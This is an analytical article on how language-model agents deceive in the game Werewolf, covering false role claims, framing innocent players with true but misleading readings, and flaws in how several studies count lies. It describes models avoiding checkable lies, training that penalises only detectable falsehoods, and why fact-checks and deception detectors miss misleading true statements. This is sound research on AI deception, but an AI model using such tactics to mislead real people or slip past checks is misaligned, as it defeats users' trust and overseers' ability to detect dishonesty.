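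The agent's design may have contributed to the problem. Xu and colleagues have the model condense the game into a record and drop any statement that it never cites as evidence about a player's role. An agent's own false claim could disappear this way, although they don't offer this explanation. They say the problem became milder when the trained network chose among several candidate speeches, but they don't give a figure.

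The models that Fauchard and colleagues used plan to avoid such contradictions. One werewolf reminds itself to keep its statements short and not contradict "any announced facts". Another, told to care only about its own survival, decides to avoid "inventing verifiable facts". Neither note shows that the werewolf's later speeches were consistent.

Ye and colleagues had an outside model check MaKTO's practice speeches for faulty logic, self-contradiction and conflicts with the observable facts. They combined its verdicts with labels based on votes and night actions, and collected about 12,000 good examples and 8,000 bad ones.

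They then trained the model with a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, which can learn from a single labelled response and doesn't need a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. For each response, the method calculates r, the logarithm of how likely the model is to produce it divided by how likely a fixed reference model is to do so. Training then tries to increase

0.7 × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good response, and

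1.0 × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one

Here σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β sets how sharply σ responds, and z₀ is a baseline that measures how far the model has moved from the reference. The model therefore becomes more likely to repeat good responses and less likely to repeat bad ones. The weights roughly balance the two groups, since 12,000 × 0.7 is 8,400 and 8,000 × 1.0 is 8,000.

A doctor who says he learned nothing in the night should fail this check, but Taylor's record would pass, because nothing the village could observe contradicts it. A false seer who clears an innocent player should also pass. So the training discourages werewolves only from telling lies that other players could disprove. The vote-based labels add to this by counting a werewolf's speech as good if the village doesn't vote him out afterwards.

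It isn't clear how much the checker contributed. In Ye and colleagues' test with smaller models, labelling individual decisions gave an average win rate of 54.5%, against 45.8% for labelling every decision by whether the team won. But the test covered all three kinds of label together, and they don't report how often the checker was wrong. They also acknowledge that MaKTO still sometimes contradicts itself in long conversations.

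## Framing innocent players

A werewolf who wants an innocent player voted out often doesn't need to tell a lie that the game record could contradict. The werewolf knows the accused is innocent, so the accusation is insincere even when every sentence in it is true.

In some logged games, werewolves choose a target before they have a reason. In a night discussion that Foaster prints, a GPT-5 werewolf tells her partner, "Tomorrow I'll float suspicion on Bob so he tangles with Jules." The first day's discussion hadn't begun, so she wasn't reacting to anything Bob said in it. In another game, Diana, also a GPT-5 werewolf, wrote privately that she wanted a "mis-elim" (players' shorthand for voting out the wrong person) on Charlie. In public she said that the day's choice was between Charlie and Jules and that she would vote for Charlie.

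### Invented results, invented actions and damning readings

Suppose Player 6, a villager, said yesterday that she wasn't sure about Player 2. A werewolf could invent a result by saying that he checked her and found that she was a werewolf, as Grok-4 did when it claimed to have checked Eve, the real seer. He could invent an action by misquoting her as having defended Player 2. Or he could accurately say that she wouldn't commit herself on Player 2, but falsely claim that she must be protecting him.

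Accusations based on invented actions are hard to find among Foaster's published examples. The closest comes from the last day of a game, when the remaining players were Alice (a GPT-5-mini werewolf and the mayor), Hugo (the witch) and Oscar (a villager). Oscar wrongly remembered that Hugo had pushed to vote out Diana on the first day. Alice replied that Hugo had consistently argued against Grace, and that Oscar himself had wanted to vote out Diana. She called Oscar's version a "convenient rewriting of history", voted for him and won.

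Foaster writes that Alice was right about Oscar's inconsistency but muddled the facts. Foaster doesn't print the first day's speeches, so it's unclear whether Oscar had argued for voting out Diana. Alice either treated an honest lapse of memory as a sign of guilt or, if Oscar never made that argument, accused him of something he hadn't done.

Misquoting other players can also expose a werewolf. In another game, a GPT-5 witch gave four reasons for suspecting a player called Grace, including that Grace had misrepresented two other players' arguments. The witch poisoned her, and the village won.

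### Convicting a seer of evasiveness

Foaster's examples contain many more damning readings. (Foaster reuses names, so a Liam or Charlie in one game is a different player in the next.) In one game GPT-5 played both werewolves, Charlie and Mona, and Mona was mayor. Liam, the real seer, had promised decisive leadership when he ran for mayor, but he spoke cautiously on the first day, as seers often do to survive the night.

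Charlie named Liam as his strongest early suspect, saying Liam had "stayed very safe" and taken no stance. Mona pointed to the same mismatch between Liam's campaign and his behaviour. She told him to answer Charlie's two questions, and also asked whom he would vote for if the vote were in two minutes and which player he thought was very likely not a werewolf. The village voted Liam out.

Liam had been cautious, though Mona's complaint that he named no suspect "until prompted" implies that he named one when asked. Her question about who was not a werewolf was especially awkward for him because, if his check had cleared somebody, he could not explain how he knew without revealing that he was the seer.

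Caution is also weak evidence of guilt. Nobody had died in the night, so a plain villager faced five other players: two werewolves, the seer, the witch and one more villager. If werewolves, seers and witches are each cautious 60% of the time and plain villagers 20%, a cautious player has a 46% chance of being a werewolf, against 40% for a player picked at random. The chance that a cautious player is the seer or the witch is also 46%, so a village that votes out cautious players will often lose one of the two it most needs.

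### The "suspicious bloc"

Gemini 2.5 Pro used the same approach to rescue a werewolf partner who had made a mistake. The partner had suggested that the player saved by the witch come forward. Under Foaster's rules, targets don't learn that they were attacked, so only a witch who had saved herself could have answered. Three villagers, Oscar, Diana and the seer Mona, recognised that a werewolf would want this and accused him.

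His partner Grace didn't defend the suggestion and even called it clumsy. She said the real problem was "a suspicious bloc", because the three accusers had made the same point almost word for word. She proposed voting out Mona to test the bloc. The mayor, a villager called Eve, was convinced and led the vote against Mona.

The three accusers had made the same point, so checking their statements would only have confirmed Grace's description. But people who notice the same mistake tend to say similar things about it, and Grace knew this had happened here.

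Eve could have found a flaw in the theory by counting. The game has only two werewolves, so at least one member of a bloc of three had to be innocent. If one innocent player could make that accusation in those words, the others could have done so for the same reason. Testing the theory was also very risky, since with six players alive a single wrong vote could lose the game.

### A true report as an "overreach"

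In game 15, grok-4-fast-reasoning played a werewolf, Charlie, who had just become mayor. Alice, the real seer, reported his role in her first speech. Charlie replied that her "direct suspicion" of him felt like "an overreach on day one", that she had no evidence tying him to the quiet night, and that dividing the village would help the wolves. He called her "the disruptor" and asked everyone to vote her out, which they did.

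Charlie called the report a suspicion, which made it sound like an opinion that needed evidence, even though the check was the evidence. In the version of the speech that Foaster published, he never says that the check is false or that Alice is a werewolf. A search for only explicit accusations would miss this speech, although its case for removing Alice only makes sense if she is on the werewolves' side.

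Either Alice was the seer and Charlie was a werewolf, or Alice was lying. A real seer who finds that the mayor is a werewolf has good reason to say so at once, because the mayor breaks ties. If anything, Alice's early report made her claim more believable.

### Paired attacks, and a village that asked for quotations

GPT-5-mini's werewolves often make the same accusation together. In one game, after the werewolves killed the seer on the first night, a villager named Iris looked for a lead by asking everyone to explain their votes for mayor. She pointed out that Charlie and Jules had voted for each other. Both were werewolves, and Jules had become mayor.

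Charlie said that another player's question came across as a push to "frame or pressure someone very early". Jules said that she had "singled out Charlie" and that this felt like aggressive pressure. The vote tied, and Jules used his tie-break to eliminate her.

Iris did ask the question, so Jules was mostly putting a damning interpretation on something she really said. But by Foaster's account she had named both Jules and Charlie, and Jules left himself out when he said that she singled out Charlie. A villager who remembered this could have corrected him, which would have brought the discussion back to the two votes she was asking about.

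The same tactic failed when the villagers demanded evidence. Two GPT-5-mini werewolves, Liam and Katia, both named a villager called Charlie as their top suspect. Liam accused him of "leadership posturing" and Katia accused him of a "power play". Iris, a villager in this game too, noticed that Katia had copied Liam point for point and said, "I want examples, not vibes." The mayor told Liam to quote the posturing and show the mismatch, and told Katia to give an example or change her mind. Liam could not give an example, and the village voted him out.

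The charge was similar to the one that had convicted the cautious seer, but the GPT-5 werewolves had pointed to a real mismatch between a campaign promise and a day's behaviour. If the village had asked them for an example, they would probably have given one.

Unlike the three accusers in the "bloc" game, Liam and Katia cited no event that would have led each of them to the same suspicion independently, so the similarity between their speeches was better evidence that they were partners.

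### Do stronger models tell fewer checkable lies?

The GPT-3.5 werewolves in the 2023 games of Xu, Wang and colleagues made much weaker accusations. One seconded another player's false accusation without saying what it had observed. Another announced a vote against a villager without giving a reason, and the next two players to speak declined to follow. In the full game that the paper prints, the seer publicly named Player 2 as a werewolf. The next day Player 2 said that this accuser was probably the seer, which is nearly the opposite of what Charlie did to Alice.

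Later models build their own cases against innocent players much more often, at least in the games Foaster chose to publish. The table lists some of their framing attempts with each model's rating as a werewolf.

| Model | Werewolf rating | What the werewolves did | Could a record disprove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1508 | Called a cautious seer evasive | No |
| grok-4-fast-reasoning | 1242 | Called a seer's true report an overreach | No |
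| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1163 | Called three correct accusers a bloc | No |
| Grok-4 | 1134 | Invented a check on the real seer | Yes, the record of the night |
| GPT-5-mini | 1107 | Called a villager's question aggressive | Only the detail about whom she named |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 931 | Called a villager first quiet, then "suddenly helpful" | Probably not |

The three highest-rated models in the table all used damning readings, which fits the idea that stronger models avoid lies that others can check. Foaster writes that GPT-5 doesn't frame innocent players "with simple lies", and that the later version of Kimi-K2 prefers to amplify a small, legitimate suspicion. But the weakest model used a damning reading too. GPT-5's readings were more specific, and that may matter more than their literal truth.

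What a werewolf says also depends on its situation. Grok-4 invented its check after the real seer had accused it, when a remark about her tone might not have been enough. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, invented a doctor's whole record when the village was about to vote it out. A strong model may prefer to interpret innocent players' behavior as suspicious while it is safe, and make up evidence when it is at risk of being voted out.

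The prompt may also encourage framing. One prompt in *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) instructs the agent to persuade others that someone else is the werewolf without drawing suspicion to itself or its teammate. The paper's prompts also suggest pointing out suspicious actions or statements. A model that follows this advice will present other players' behavior as incriminating, whether or not it would have done so without the prompt.

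To settle any of this, researchers would need to compare every accusation that werewolves made against innocent players with the record, rather than rely on chosen examples, and count the three kinds for each model in similar situations. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some of this data in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, where they marked 1,224 suspicions and accusations in 200 games between models. But they sorted the messages by how directly each one accused somebody, and they leave to future work whether stronger models accuse more strategically.

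### What a fact-check catches

Researchers can catch an invented check result by comparing it with the record of the night. The Werewolf framework used in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) would make this easier because it logs claims about roles and night actions separately from opinions about other players. A program could look up a claimed check and see whether it happened. If a player only gives the opinion that an innocent Player 6 is a werewolf, there is no night action to look up. The program could establish only that the opinion is mistaken, as many villagers' opinions are.

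Players can catch an invented action more easily themselves, since everyone heard the original speech, but they still have to trust what they know. In one of Foaster's games, a werewolf thanked the witch for saving him, although the real witch, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, had saved somebody else. She confirmed his story anyway and concluded that an innocent player must be a werewolf.

A fact-check won't catch a werewolf who makes an innocent player look guilty using only true facts. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests ways of detecting deception from a model's internal activity, includes 1,457 werewolf statements in which a judge found no falsehood. The researchers balanced the dataset, so this number doesn't show how common such statements are, and some may be harmless remarks. Still, a detector trained only to find false sentences would pass over a lot of what werewolves say.

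Tone doesn't help much in identifying werewolves either. Li and colleagues used a DeepSeek model for every player and found that werewolves were as polite as villagers. Across all players, 88% of the remarks that might offend a listener were blunt.

Asking for quotations can even help a werewolf frame an innocent player. In one game a werewolf said he would vote for Hugo, the real seer, because Hugo had given "no quoted contradictions". Hugo's evidence was a private check, so he had nothing to quote unless he revealed his role, and the Gemini 2.5 Flash villagers voted him out. In another game a werewolf mayor demanded a clear example from Bob, a villager who had correctly accused her partner. When he couldn't provide one, the village voted him out by four to one. The demand works as well against a villager who has a correct suspicion but little evidence as it does against a werewolf with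 a vague case.

A villager can judge an accusation better by asking whether an innocent player would have behaved the same way and who gains if the accused is eliminated. They can also consider how much they trust the accuser, but models do this unevenly. Yang and colleagues asked 40 configurations of open-weight models to rate players from a villager's position on a scale from −3 (village) to +3 (werewolf). When a model already trusted the accuser, a werewolf's false accusation moved the model's rating of the target 0.97 points towards werewolf, compared with 0.94 for a villager's true accusation.

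In a small extra test with six leading closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a direct accusation from a werewolf made the models slightly less suspicious of the target and more suspicious of the accuser. But if they already trusted the werewolf, the accusation raised their suspicion of the target by 0.81. Yang and colleagues showed each model its own earlier judgment before asking how much it had changed, which may have affected the size of these shifts.

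## How often models lie about roles

In published games, models playing werewolves sometimes lie about their roles, but these games don't show how often, because researchers and bloggers tend to print the striking ones. Studies of Werewolf also differ widely in what they count and what they divide it by. In 2023, Xu, Wang and colleagues counted "camouflage", which covered cautious seers as well as lying werewolves, so their count can't be turned into a rate of lying by werewolves.

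The table compares the main figures from later work. The WOLF percentages by role and by type, and the percentages for *Triadic Werewolf*, are calculated from counts in the papers.

| Study | Game and models | What it counts | Who decides | Reported figure | False seer, witch or doctor claims counted separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | One Night Ultimate Werewolf; GPT-4 | Speeches in 120 games | The speaker, by choosing a tactic before speaking | Deceptive: about 75% for werewolves, 2% for villagers | No |
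| Agarwal and colleagues, abstract | WOLF, 8 players; model not named | Werewolves' turns, within 7,320 statements | The speaker, afterwards | Deceptive: 31% | No |
| Agarwal and colleagues, results by role | The same | 324 statements | The speaker, afterwards | Deceptive: 76% for werewolves, 71% for villagers | No |
| Agarwal and colleagues, results by type | The same | 710 statements | The speaker, afterwards | Deceptive: 40% over all roles, including 28 fabrications | No |
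| *Triadic Werewolf* | 10 players with a jester and no seer; GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B | 3,992 statements in 60 games | The speaker, afterwards | Deceptive: 97% for werewolves, 3% for villagers | No, only inside a wider label |
| Foaster | 6 players; seven models | Daytime votes | The result of the vote | Innocent player voted out: 93% for GPT-5 werewolves, 14% for GPT-OSS-120B, on Day 1 | No, it counts no statements |
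| Yui | Kaggle Game Arena, 8 players; eight models | 31,479 games | Yui | One game with a complete false doctor record | Only this extreme case |

The figures for werewolves range from 31% to 97%, mostly because the studies use different counting methods. Newer models have since replaced nearly all the ones named here, so none of the figures describes current systems.

### The conflicting totals in WOLF

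The figure in WOLF's abstract is the easiest to quote but also the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 games and collected, for each statement, the speaker's own label and a verdict from every other living player.

The abstract gives 7,320 statements, or about 73 per game. The results section gives a total of 324 statements and an average of 32.4 per game. At that average, 100 games would produce 3,240 statements, and ten games would produce 324. The breakdown by role also adds up to 324, but the breakdown by type of deception adds up to 710.

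Other figures also seem to come from ten games. The other players made 1,711 judgments, about five for each of the 324 statements, as one would expect in an eight-player game that loses players as it goes on. The werewolves won 70 games, the village won 10, and 20 had no declared winner. These are all multiples of ten, though that could be a coincidence.

However, Agarwal and colleagues report about 21 hours of computing time in total, which fits 100 games at 12 to 13 minutes each. They may have played all 100 games and built some tables from a subset, but the paper doesn't describe one.

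The rates conflict as well. According to the abstract, werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns, but in the breakdown by role they marked 56 of their 74 statements (76%) as deceptive. Villagers marked 107 of 150 (71%), and the rates for seers and doctors were close to that. With so few statements, the difference between werewolves and villagers could easily be chance.

The text also gives an overall rate of 69.4%, but the counts by role add up to 235 of 324, or 72.5%, and the breakdown by type implies only 40%. If that 40% and the abstract's 31% for werewolves described the same set of statements, and werewolves made 23% of them, as in the breakdown by role, then the other players would have deceived in about 43% of their statements, more often than the werewolves did.

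A "turn" in the abstract may not be the same as a "statement" in the tables, but the paper doesn't define the difference. The 31% is therefore a poor figure to cite for how often models lie in Werewolf.

### Did the other players catch the outright lies?

Agarwal and colleagues write that omissions often slip by, while other players flag fabrications more reliably. Their own table has the opposite pattern.

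| Speaker's own label | Statements | Average share of observers who flagged them |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 129 | 57.5% |
| None (truthful) | 426 | 51.4% |
| Misdirection | 51 | 45.5% |
| Fabrication | 28 | 40.1% |
| Distortion | 76 | 35.5% |

Observers were more likely to flag a truthful statement than a fabricated one. Across the four deceptive types, they flagged about 48% of statements, slightly less than the rate for truthful ones. The table therefore does not support the idea that observers catch crude lies and miss subtle ones.

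Twenty-eight fabrications are too few to show that inventing facts is safer than withholding them, and the table doesn't separate werewolves from seers and doctors, who also withhold facts and often attract suspicion for it. The idea is still plausible, because a vague player gives the village nothing to work with and a confident false report at least sounds like information.

The abstract's claim that peers detect deception with 71–73% precision also needs care, because an observer who flagged statements at random would reach about 72%. Precision is the share of flagged statements that the speaker had marked deceptive, and about 72% of all judgments in the paper's table of observer accuracy concerned such statements.

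Agarwal and colleagues report that observers were 52% accurate overall, but an observer who called every statement deceptive would have been right 72% of the time. The counts printed beside the 52% figure give 57% accuracy, 77% precision and 57% recall (the share of deceptive statements that observers flagged), but the paper reports 52%, 72% and 48%.

By those counts, observers flagged 57% of deceptive statements and 44% of honest ones, so they were slightly better than chance at detecting deception. In the breakdown by type, they were no better than chance. The two tables may cover different games.

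The remaining evidence from WOLF is fairly modest. Players on both teams labelled many of their own statements as deceptive, including 129 as omission and 28 as fabrication. If speakers labelled every false seer or doctor claim as a fabrication, at most 28 of the 710 statements, about 4%, contained one. The true share would be lower, because made-up accusations also count as fabrications. But a werewolf might instead label "I'm the seer" as misdirection, so 4% is only a rough upper limit.

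### Werewolves who call nearly everything deceptive

*Triadic Werewolf* uses WOLF's software and self-labelling method, and its totals do add up. Three models played 20 games each, with the same model in every seat. In half the games, the jester could read notes the model had written after earlier games. The seer has been removed, so the doctor is the only power role a werewolf could falsely claim.

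The next table pools both halves. The first figure in each cell is the share of statements that speakers marked as deceptive, and the second is the average share of the other players who flagged them.

| Model | Werewolves | Doctors | Villagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% / 94% | 43% / 56% | 2% / 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | nearly 100% / 84% | 12% / 17% | 0% / 9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% / 89% | 23% / 39% | 6% / 27% |

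The villagers' figures suggest that rates from different studies may not be comparable. Plain villagers marked 71% of their own statements as deceptive in WOLF and 3% here, although both papers ask the speaker for a verdict after each statement. Villagers have no secret role to hide, so their behavior probably didn't differ that much. More likely, differences between the models or in the exact wording of the question changed what counted as deceptive. Readers can't check this from the papers alone because WOLF doesn't name its model.

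The rate for werewolves is near 100% because their prompt instructs them to "blend in perfectly" and mimic how a genuine villager would think, and the label depends on whether they tried to mislead. After each statement, the speaker is asked whether it tried to mislead others about its role, suspicions or knowledge. A werewolf that says "let's hear from everyone first" can truthfully answer yes. The label therefore records that the model is knowingly playing a hidden role, and it would be the same if the werewolf never said anything false.

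Werewolves marked at least 85% of their statements as deceptive in every round, so this measure can't show whether they start telling bolder lies once the village suspects them.

Doctors are a more informative case, because their prompt tells them to act as regular villagers and keep their role secret unless they have to reveal it. DeepSeek-V3.1 doctors labelled 43% of their own statements deceptive, compared with 12% for GPT-4.1 doctors. Self-labels can't show whether the DeepSeek doctors hid more or applied the word "deceptive" more readily to the same behaviour.

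Asking the other players doesn't solve this, because in these games the speaker and its judges are copies of the same model and may share the same idea of what deception is. The judges also flagged honest villagers as deceptive much more often than the villagers flagged themselves.

GPT-4.1 werewolves labeled 59% of their own statements "strategic deception" when the jester had no notes, and 72% when it did. The label covers misrepresenting one's role or intentions. In the games without notes, each werewolf applied it to about three statements per game on average. A werewolf is unlikely to have claimed to be the doctor three times in a typical game, so most of these statements were probably ordinary villager talk from a player with hidden intentions.

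The paper also reports that GPT-4.1 used no fabrications, but the model could still have falsely claimed to be the doctor and labeled that claim strategic.

*Triadic Werewolf* concludes that each model has its own style of deception whatever its role, with DeepSeek-V3.1 preferring fabrication and Llama-3.3-70B misdirection. That may be true, but each model labels its own statements by type of deception, so the pattern could equally come from differences in how the models label. An outside reader could test this by classifying all three models' statements with one set of definitions.

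The werewolves deceived frequently but won only 5 of the 60 games, mainly because they often voted out or killed the jester, which makes them lose. In a control with GPT-4.1 and no jester, the village won all 11 games.

### Mistaken votes in Foaster's games

Foaster's "manipulation success" rate is the percentage of daytime votes in which the village eliminates an innocent player when the model plays the werewolves. It doesn't measure how often the model lies.

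| Model playing the werewolves | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2 | 53% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 32% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3 | 40% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14% | 0% |

Random voting would produce quite a high score on this measure. On the first day, two of the six players are werewolves, or two of five if somebody died in the night, so a random elimination would remove an innocent player 67% or 60% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 60% is therefore about what chance would give, and every model below it scored below chance. Only GPT-5 clearly led villages to vote worse than they would have at random.

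On the second day, the chance level is 50% if two werewolves face two other players, and 67% or 75% if one werewolf is left among three or four players, ignoring poisonings. Gemini's 44% is below all of these. Foaster interprets the fall from 60% to 44% as a sign that most models struggle to keep up a deception once the seer's checks and earlier votes are available. That may be right, but the second figure includes only games that last until the second day, so the two percentages describe different sets of games.

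The samples are also small. Each model played ten matches against each rival. If it played the werewolves in half of them, it had 30 games in that role, so Gemini's 60% would be 18 games and Kimi-K2's 53% would be 16. Foaster calls the measure a simple proxy and advises treating the differences as directional.

Even with many more games, this metric would not measure lies, because a village can vote out the wrong player without any help from the werewolves. In game 154, the Kimi-K2 villager thought no real seer would come forward so early and persuaded the others to eliminate the real one. Foaster remarks that the wolves barely needed to act, but that day still counts as a success for them under the definition.

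Werewolves can also succeed without falsely claiming a role. In the game that Foaster uses to illustrate the measure, a GPT-5 werewolf named Diana was mayor and had privately picked the villager Charlie as her target. The witch had openly claimed her role, and the seer had hinted at his. Diana ordered "No more reveals today", planning to keep both power roles alive for the day and kill the seer that night. The village voted out Charlie. In her published speeches, Diana never claimed a role she didn't have.

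The measure can also record a failure for the werewolves on a day when one of them falsely claims a power role and survives the vote. This happened in another game, probably the one in which Kimi-K2's Hugo falsely claimed to be the witch. The Qwen3 village voted out Hugo's partner on the day Hugo made the claim.

### A balanced dataset and 31,479 Kaggle games

The Werewolf statements in *Telling FIBS* can't show how often models lie either, because the researchers balanced the true and false ones to test detectors. Suppose werewolves made 2,000 statements and 1,800 of them contained a falsehood. A detector that labeled every statement false would be right 90% of the time. To prevent this, a researcher might keep all 200 true statements and only 200 of the false ones. Half of the remaining statements would then be false, and nobody could work out the original 90% from them.

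Kaggle's Game Arena provides a much larger set of games. In the first of two posts about them, Yui analyses 882,510 chat messages from 31,479 games between eight models, focusing mainly on what deception sounds like. Yui argues that the models' deception lacks the hedging and psychological distancing that researchers have found in human liars, and describes it as "quiet mechanical confidence". In the second post, Yui adds that Gemini 3 Pro had the least detectable signals of the eight models, and that it neither over-asserts nor over-hedges.

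These findings are about style. A difference in tone between werewolves and villagers wouldn't show how many of the werewolves' messages contained a false role or an invented result, because a werewolf can also say something true with quiet confidence.

The second post comes closest to giving a frequency when Yui calls Taylor's complete false doctor record unique in the dataset. That would be a rate of one game in 31,479, but only for a very elaborate lie that few werewolves ever have reason to tell. Taylor needed to survive until the fourth day, be the last werewolf, come close to elimination and have four nights to account for. The rate wouldn't include a werewolf who simply said "I'm the doctor" on the first day.

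### A count that would allow comparison

A useful measure would be the number of false role claims per werewolf per game. A claim counts the first time a living werewolf says it holds a power role that it doesn't hold. A werewolf that repeats the claim over several days, as Taylor did, has still made one claim, while one that claims to be the witch and later the seer has made two.

Claims to be a plain villager need a separate column, because nearly every werewolf makes one and a combined count would hide the rarer and bolder lie of claiming a power role. Invented night events need their own column too, because a werewolf can invent one without claiming a power role. In one of Foaster's games, a werewolf did this by thanking the witch for a rescue that never happened.

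Researchers have the role cards, so once they identify a werewolf's role claims, a program can compare each claimed role with the real one, without anyone having to judge whether the werewolf was being deceptive. A keyword search like the one in *Tells of a Lying Machine* would also pick up sentences that aren't claims, such as a werewolf asking the seer to come forward. A language model could do the first reading, with people checking a sample and reporting how often they agreed with it.

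Each entry should include the role, the day and whether anyone had already accused the werewolf. The table shows what the entries for four werewolves from earlier sections would look like.

| Werewolf | False power-role claim | Day | Accused first? | Real holder alive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob (Grok-4), Foaster game 65 | Seer | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Hugo (Kimi-K2), Foaster | Witch | 1 | Yes | Yes |
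| Taylor (Gemini 3 Pro), Kaggle game 74048843 | Doctor | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Charlie (grok-4-fast-reasoning), Foaster game 15 | None in the published speeches | – | Yes | – |

All three claims followed an accusation. This fits the idea that models invent a role mainly when the village is about to vote them out, but Foaster and Yui picked these games because they were dramatic, which favors desperate bluffs over calm ones. A full count would show whether unprompted claims are rare.

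How often a model lies about its role also depends on how often it is accused. Suppose two models both falsely claim a power role in half of the games in which they are accused and in 5% of the others. If the village accuses the first model in 80% of its games and the second in 20%, the first will make 0.41 false claims per game and the second 0.14. The first would seem about three times as willing to lie about its role, although the only difference is that it is worse at avoiding suspicion. Researchers should therefore report separate rates for werewolves who have been accused and those who haven't.

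A werewolf eliminated on the first day cannot claim a role on the second, so the number of claims on each day should be divided by the number of werewolves still alive to speak that day.

False claims by the Village team would provide a baseline for judging those by werewolves. Villagers sometimes claim roles they don't have, as the hard-coded bot in the Werewolf AGI-thon did, and a model that loses track of its role may do so by accident. If a model falsely claims to be the seer almost as often when playing a villager as when playing a werewolf, its claims as a werewolf are weaker evidence of strategy. False denials, such as when the witch in one of Foaster's games told the village "I am NOT the witch", should be counted separately.

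If false role claims are rare, measuring how often they happen takes many games. Suppose werewolves falsely claim a power role in 5% of their games. Thirty games with two werewolves each would produce about three false claims, but anything from none to six would be unsurprising. If every Kaggle game had two werewolves and the eight models played the role equally often, each model would have played werewolf about 7,870 times, enough to estimate a 5% rate to within about half a percentage point.

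Rates of false role claims would be comparable only between games with similar rules and prompts. A werewolf can't pose as a witch in a game that doesn't have one, so each role needs its own rate. The prompt could matter just as much. The *Triadic Werewolf* prompt tells werewolves that their deception "should be subtle, not aggressive", which probably discourages them from claiming to be the doctor. A low count there might be due more to this instruction than to any reluctance to lie, and rerunning the same games without it would show how much it lowers the count.

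## Models compared with human players

A model's rate of false role claims would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for people playing the same game. None of the studies below gives a usable human rate, although several of the teams have recordings or logs they could use to calculate one. The studies mostly compare models with people on win rates, or on how easily a detector identifies the werewolves.

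### How often people claim a false role

The closest figures come from videos of One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short variant in which cards can change hands at night. Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, labelled 2,360 remarks from two sets of videos, one of novices and one of experienced players on YouTube. They counted a remark as false if it contradicted what the speaker knew at the time, so a player who names a card that somebody has secretly taken from him does not count as lying. The team noted by hand what each player had done in the night, and Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the labels. Human checkers agreed with it on 96.6% of a sample from the novices' games.

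Among experienced players, 51.6% of statements about their own role were false, compared with 18.9% among novices. The shares were 36.8% and 11.5% for statements offered as evidence, which would include invented checks.

These percentages cover all players, and they count a werewolf's claim to be a villager the same as a claim to be the seer. If only werewolves lied, they would have had to make more than half of all the role statements in the experienced games, though they are a minority of the players. If they made 30% of the statements and lied every time, the other players would have lied in about 31% of theirs. That is plausible in a game with a single discussion, where a villager can lie to see who contradicts them, then take it back before the vote.

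Jonnalagadda and Jones (2025), in *The Werewolf Among Us*, compared 163 human games from the same collection of videos with 19 games between models. The human transcripts tag each remark with the persuasive tactics it uses, including "identity declaration". Human villagers used that tactic relatively more than werewolves, seers or doctors did. But the tag doesn't record whether the declaration was true. The final roles listed in the transcripts aren't enough to tell, because an honest player may not know that his card has changed.

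Jonnalagadda and Jones's labels for the models' speeches are doubtful. They assigned the labels by hand and admit to doing it less carefully than the experts who labelled the human games. In one printed example, a player says "I'm Jacob, a Villager", and the label is "no strategy". In another, a player says nothing about his role, but the labels include an identity declaration. Jonnalagadda and Jones conclude that models rely overwhelmingly on calls to action while people use a wider mix of tactics. That may be true, but their data can't show which group makes more role claims.

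Written games would suit a count of claims better than videos. The 431 Werewolf BBS games that Nagayama and colleagues used are one possible source. Shibata, Miki and Nakamura (2023), in *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding*, collected 48 more Japanese games from 15 people, but published only the players' win rates, not their claims.

The expert games that Ye and colleagues collected could come closest to supplying the missing figure for how often human players falsely claim roles. Their 331 training games contain 3,759 speeches, and players took the werewolf role 940 times. The training examples built from these speeches have a field for the identity that the speaker wants to present. A program could compare that field with the speaker's real role and count false seer, witch and guard claims. The result would describe experienced Chinese players,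 mostly in nine-player games, so it would be a fair comparison for MaKTO but a poor one for models in Foaster's six-player version.

### Win rates against people

Shibata and colleagues used their logs to build Deep Wolf, an early agent for the five-player Japanese game. For each role, it chose from about 100 sentences and actions that people had used in that role, so any lie it told was one a person had told before. A small language model, trained on 32 of the games, picked the option that seemed most likely to lead to a win.

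| Role | People's win rate in games with Deep Wolf | Deep Wolf's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | 55% | 56% |
| Betrayer (the "possessed" player) | 45% | 44% |
| Seer | 60% | 25% |
| Werewolf | 52% | 29% |

Deep Wolf matched the average person as a villager or betrayer but did much worse as a seer or werewolf. Shibata and colleagues call these shortfalls significant but report neither a statistical test nor the number of games. The 29% win rate could come from two wins in seven games.

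Deep Wolf won the one full game printed in the paper as the werewolf, but its lies had little to do with the win. It repeated that it was a villager and suggested voting out Player 5, who was the betrayer, its only ally. It then announced a vote for the seer but voted for Player 5. The others voted out a villager. The next day only the seer, the betrayer and Deep Wolf were left, and the seer correctly announced that Deep Wolf was the werewolf. Deep Wolf did not reply. The betrayer, a human, said, "I am a traitor. Let's do a power play", meaning that the two of them should outvote the seer. They did so and won.

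Ye and colleagues trained a model, MaKTO, on expert games and tested it against 14 people who had each played more than 1,000 games. In 20 nine-player games, MaKTO played every seat on one team and people played the other. It won 7 of its 10 games as the werewolves and 5 of 10 as the village.

A team that wins half its games in the long run would still win at least 7 out of 10 about 17% of the time. So the result supports the claim that MaKTO plays about as well as these people, but doesn't show that it is better. In 30 further games, which mixed two to seven people with several models, MaKTO won 61.8% and the average person won 54%. Ye and colleagues give a margin of 8.3 points either way, which is slightly more than the difference.

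The wins also don't measure lying alone. Werewolves in this version can win by killing every power role, so guessing roles at night may matter as much as what they say by day. Three copies of one model may also agree on a plan more easily than three people would, while a village of six people has to agree on one suspect.

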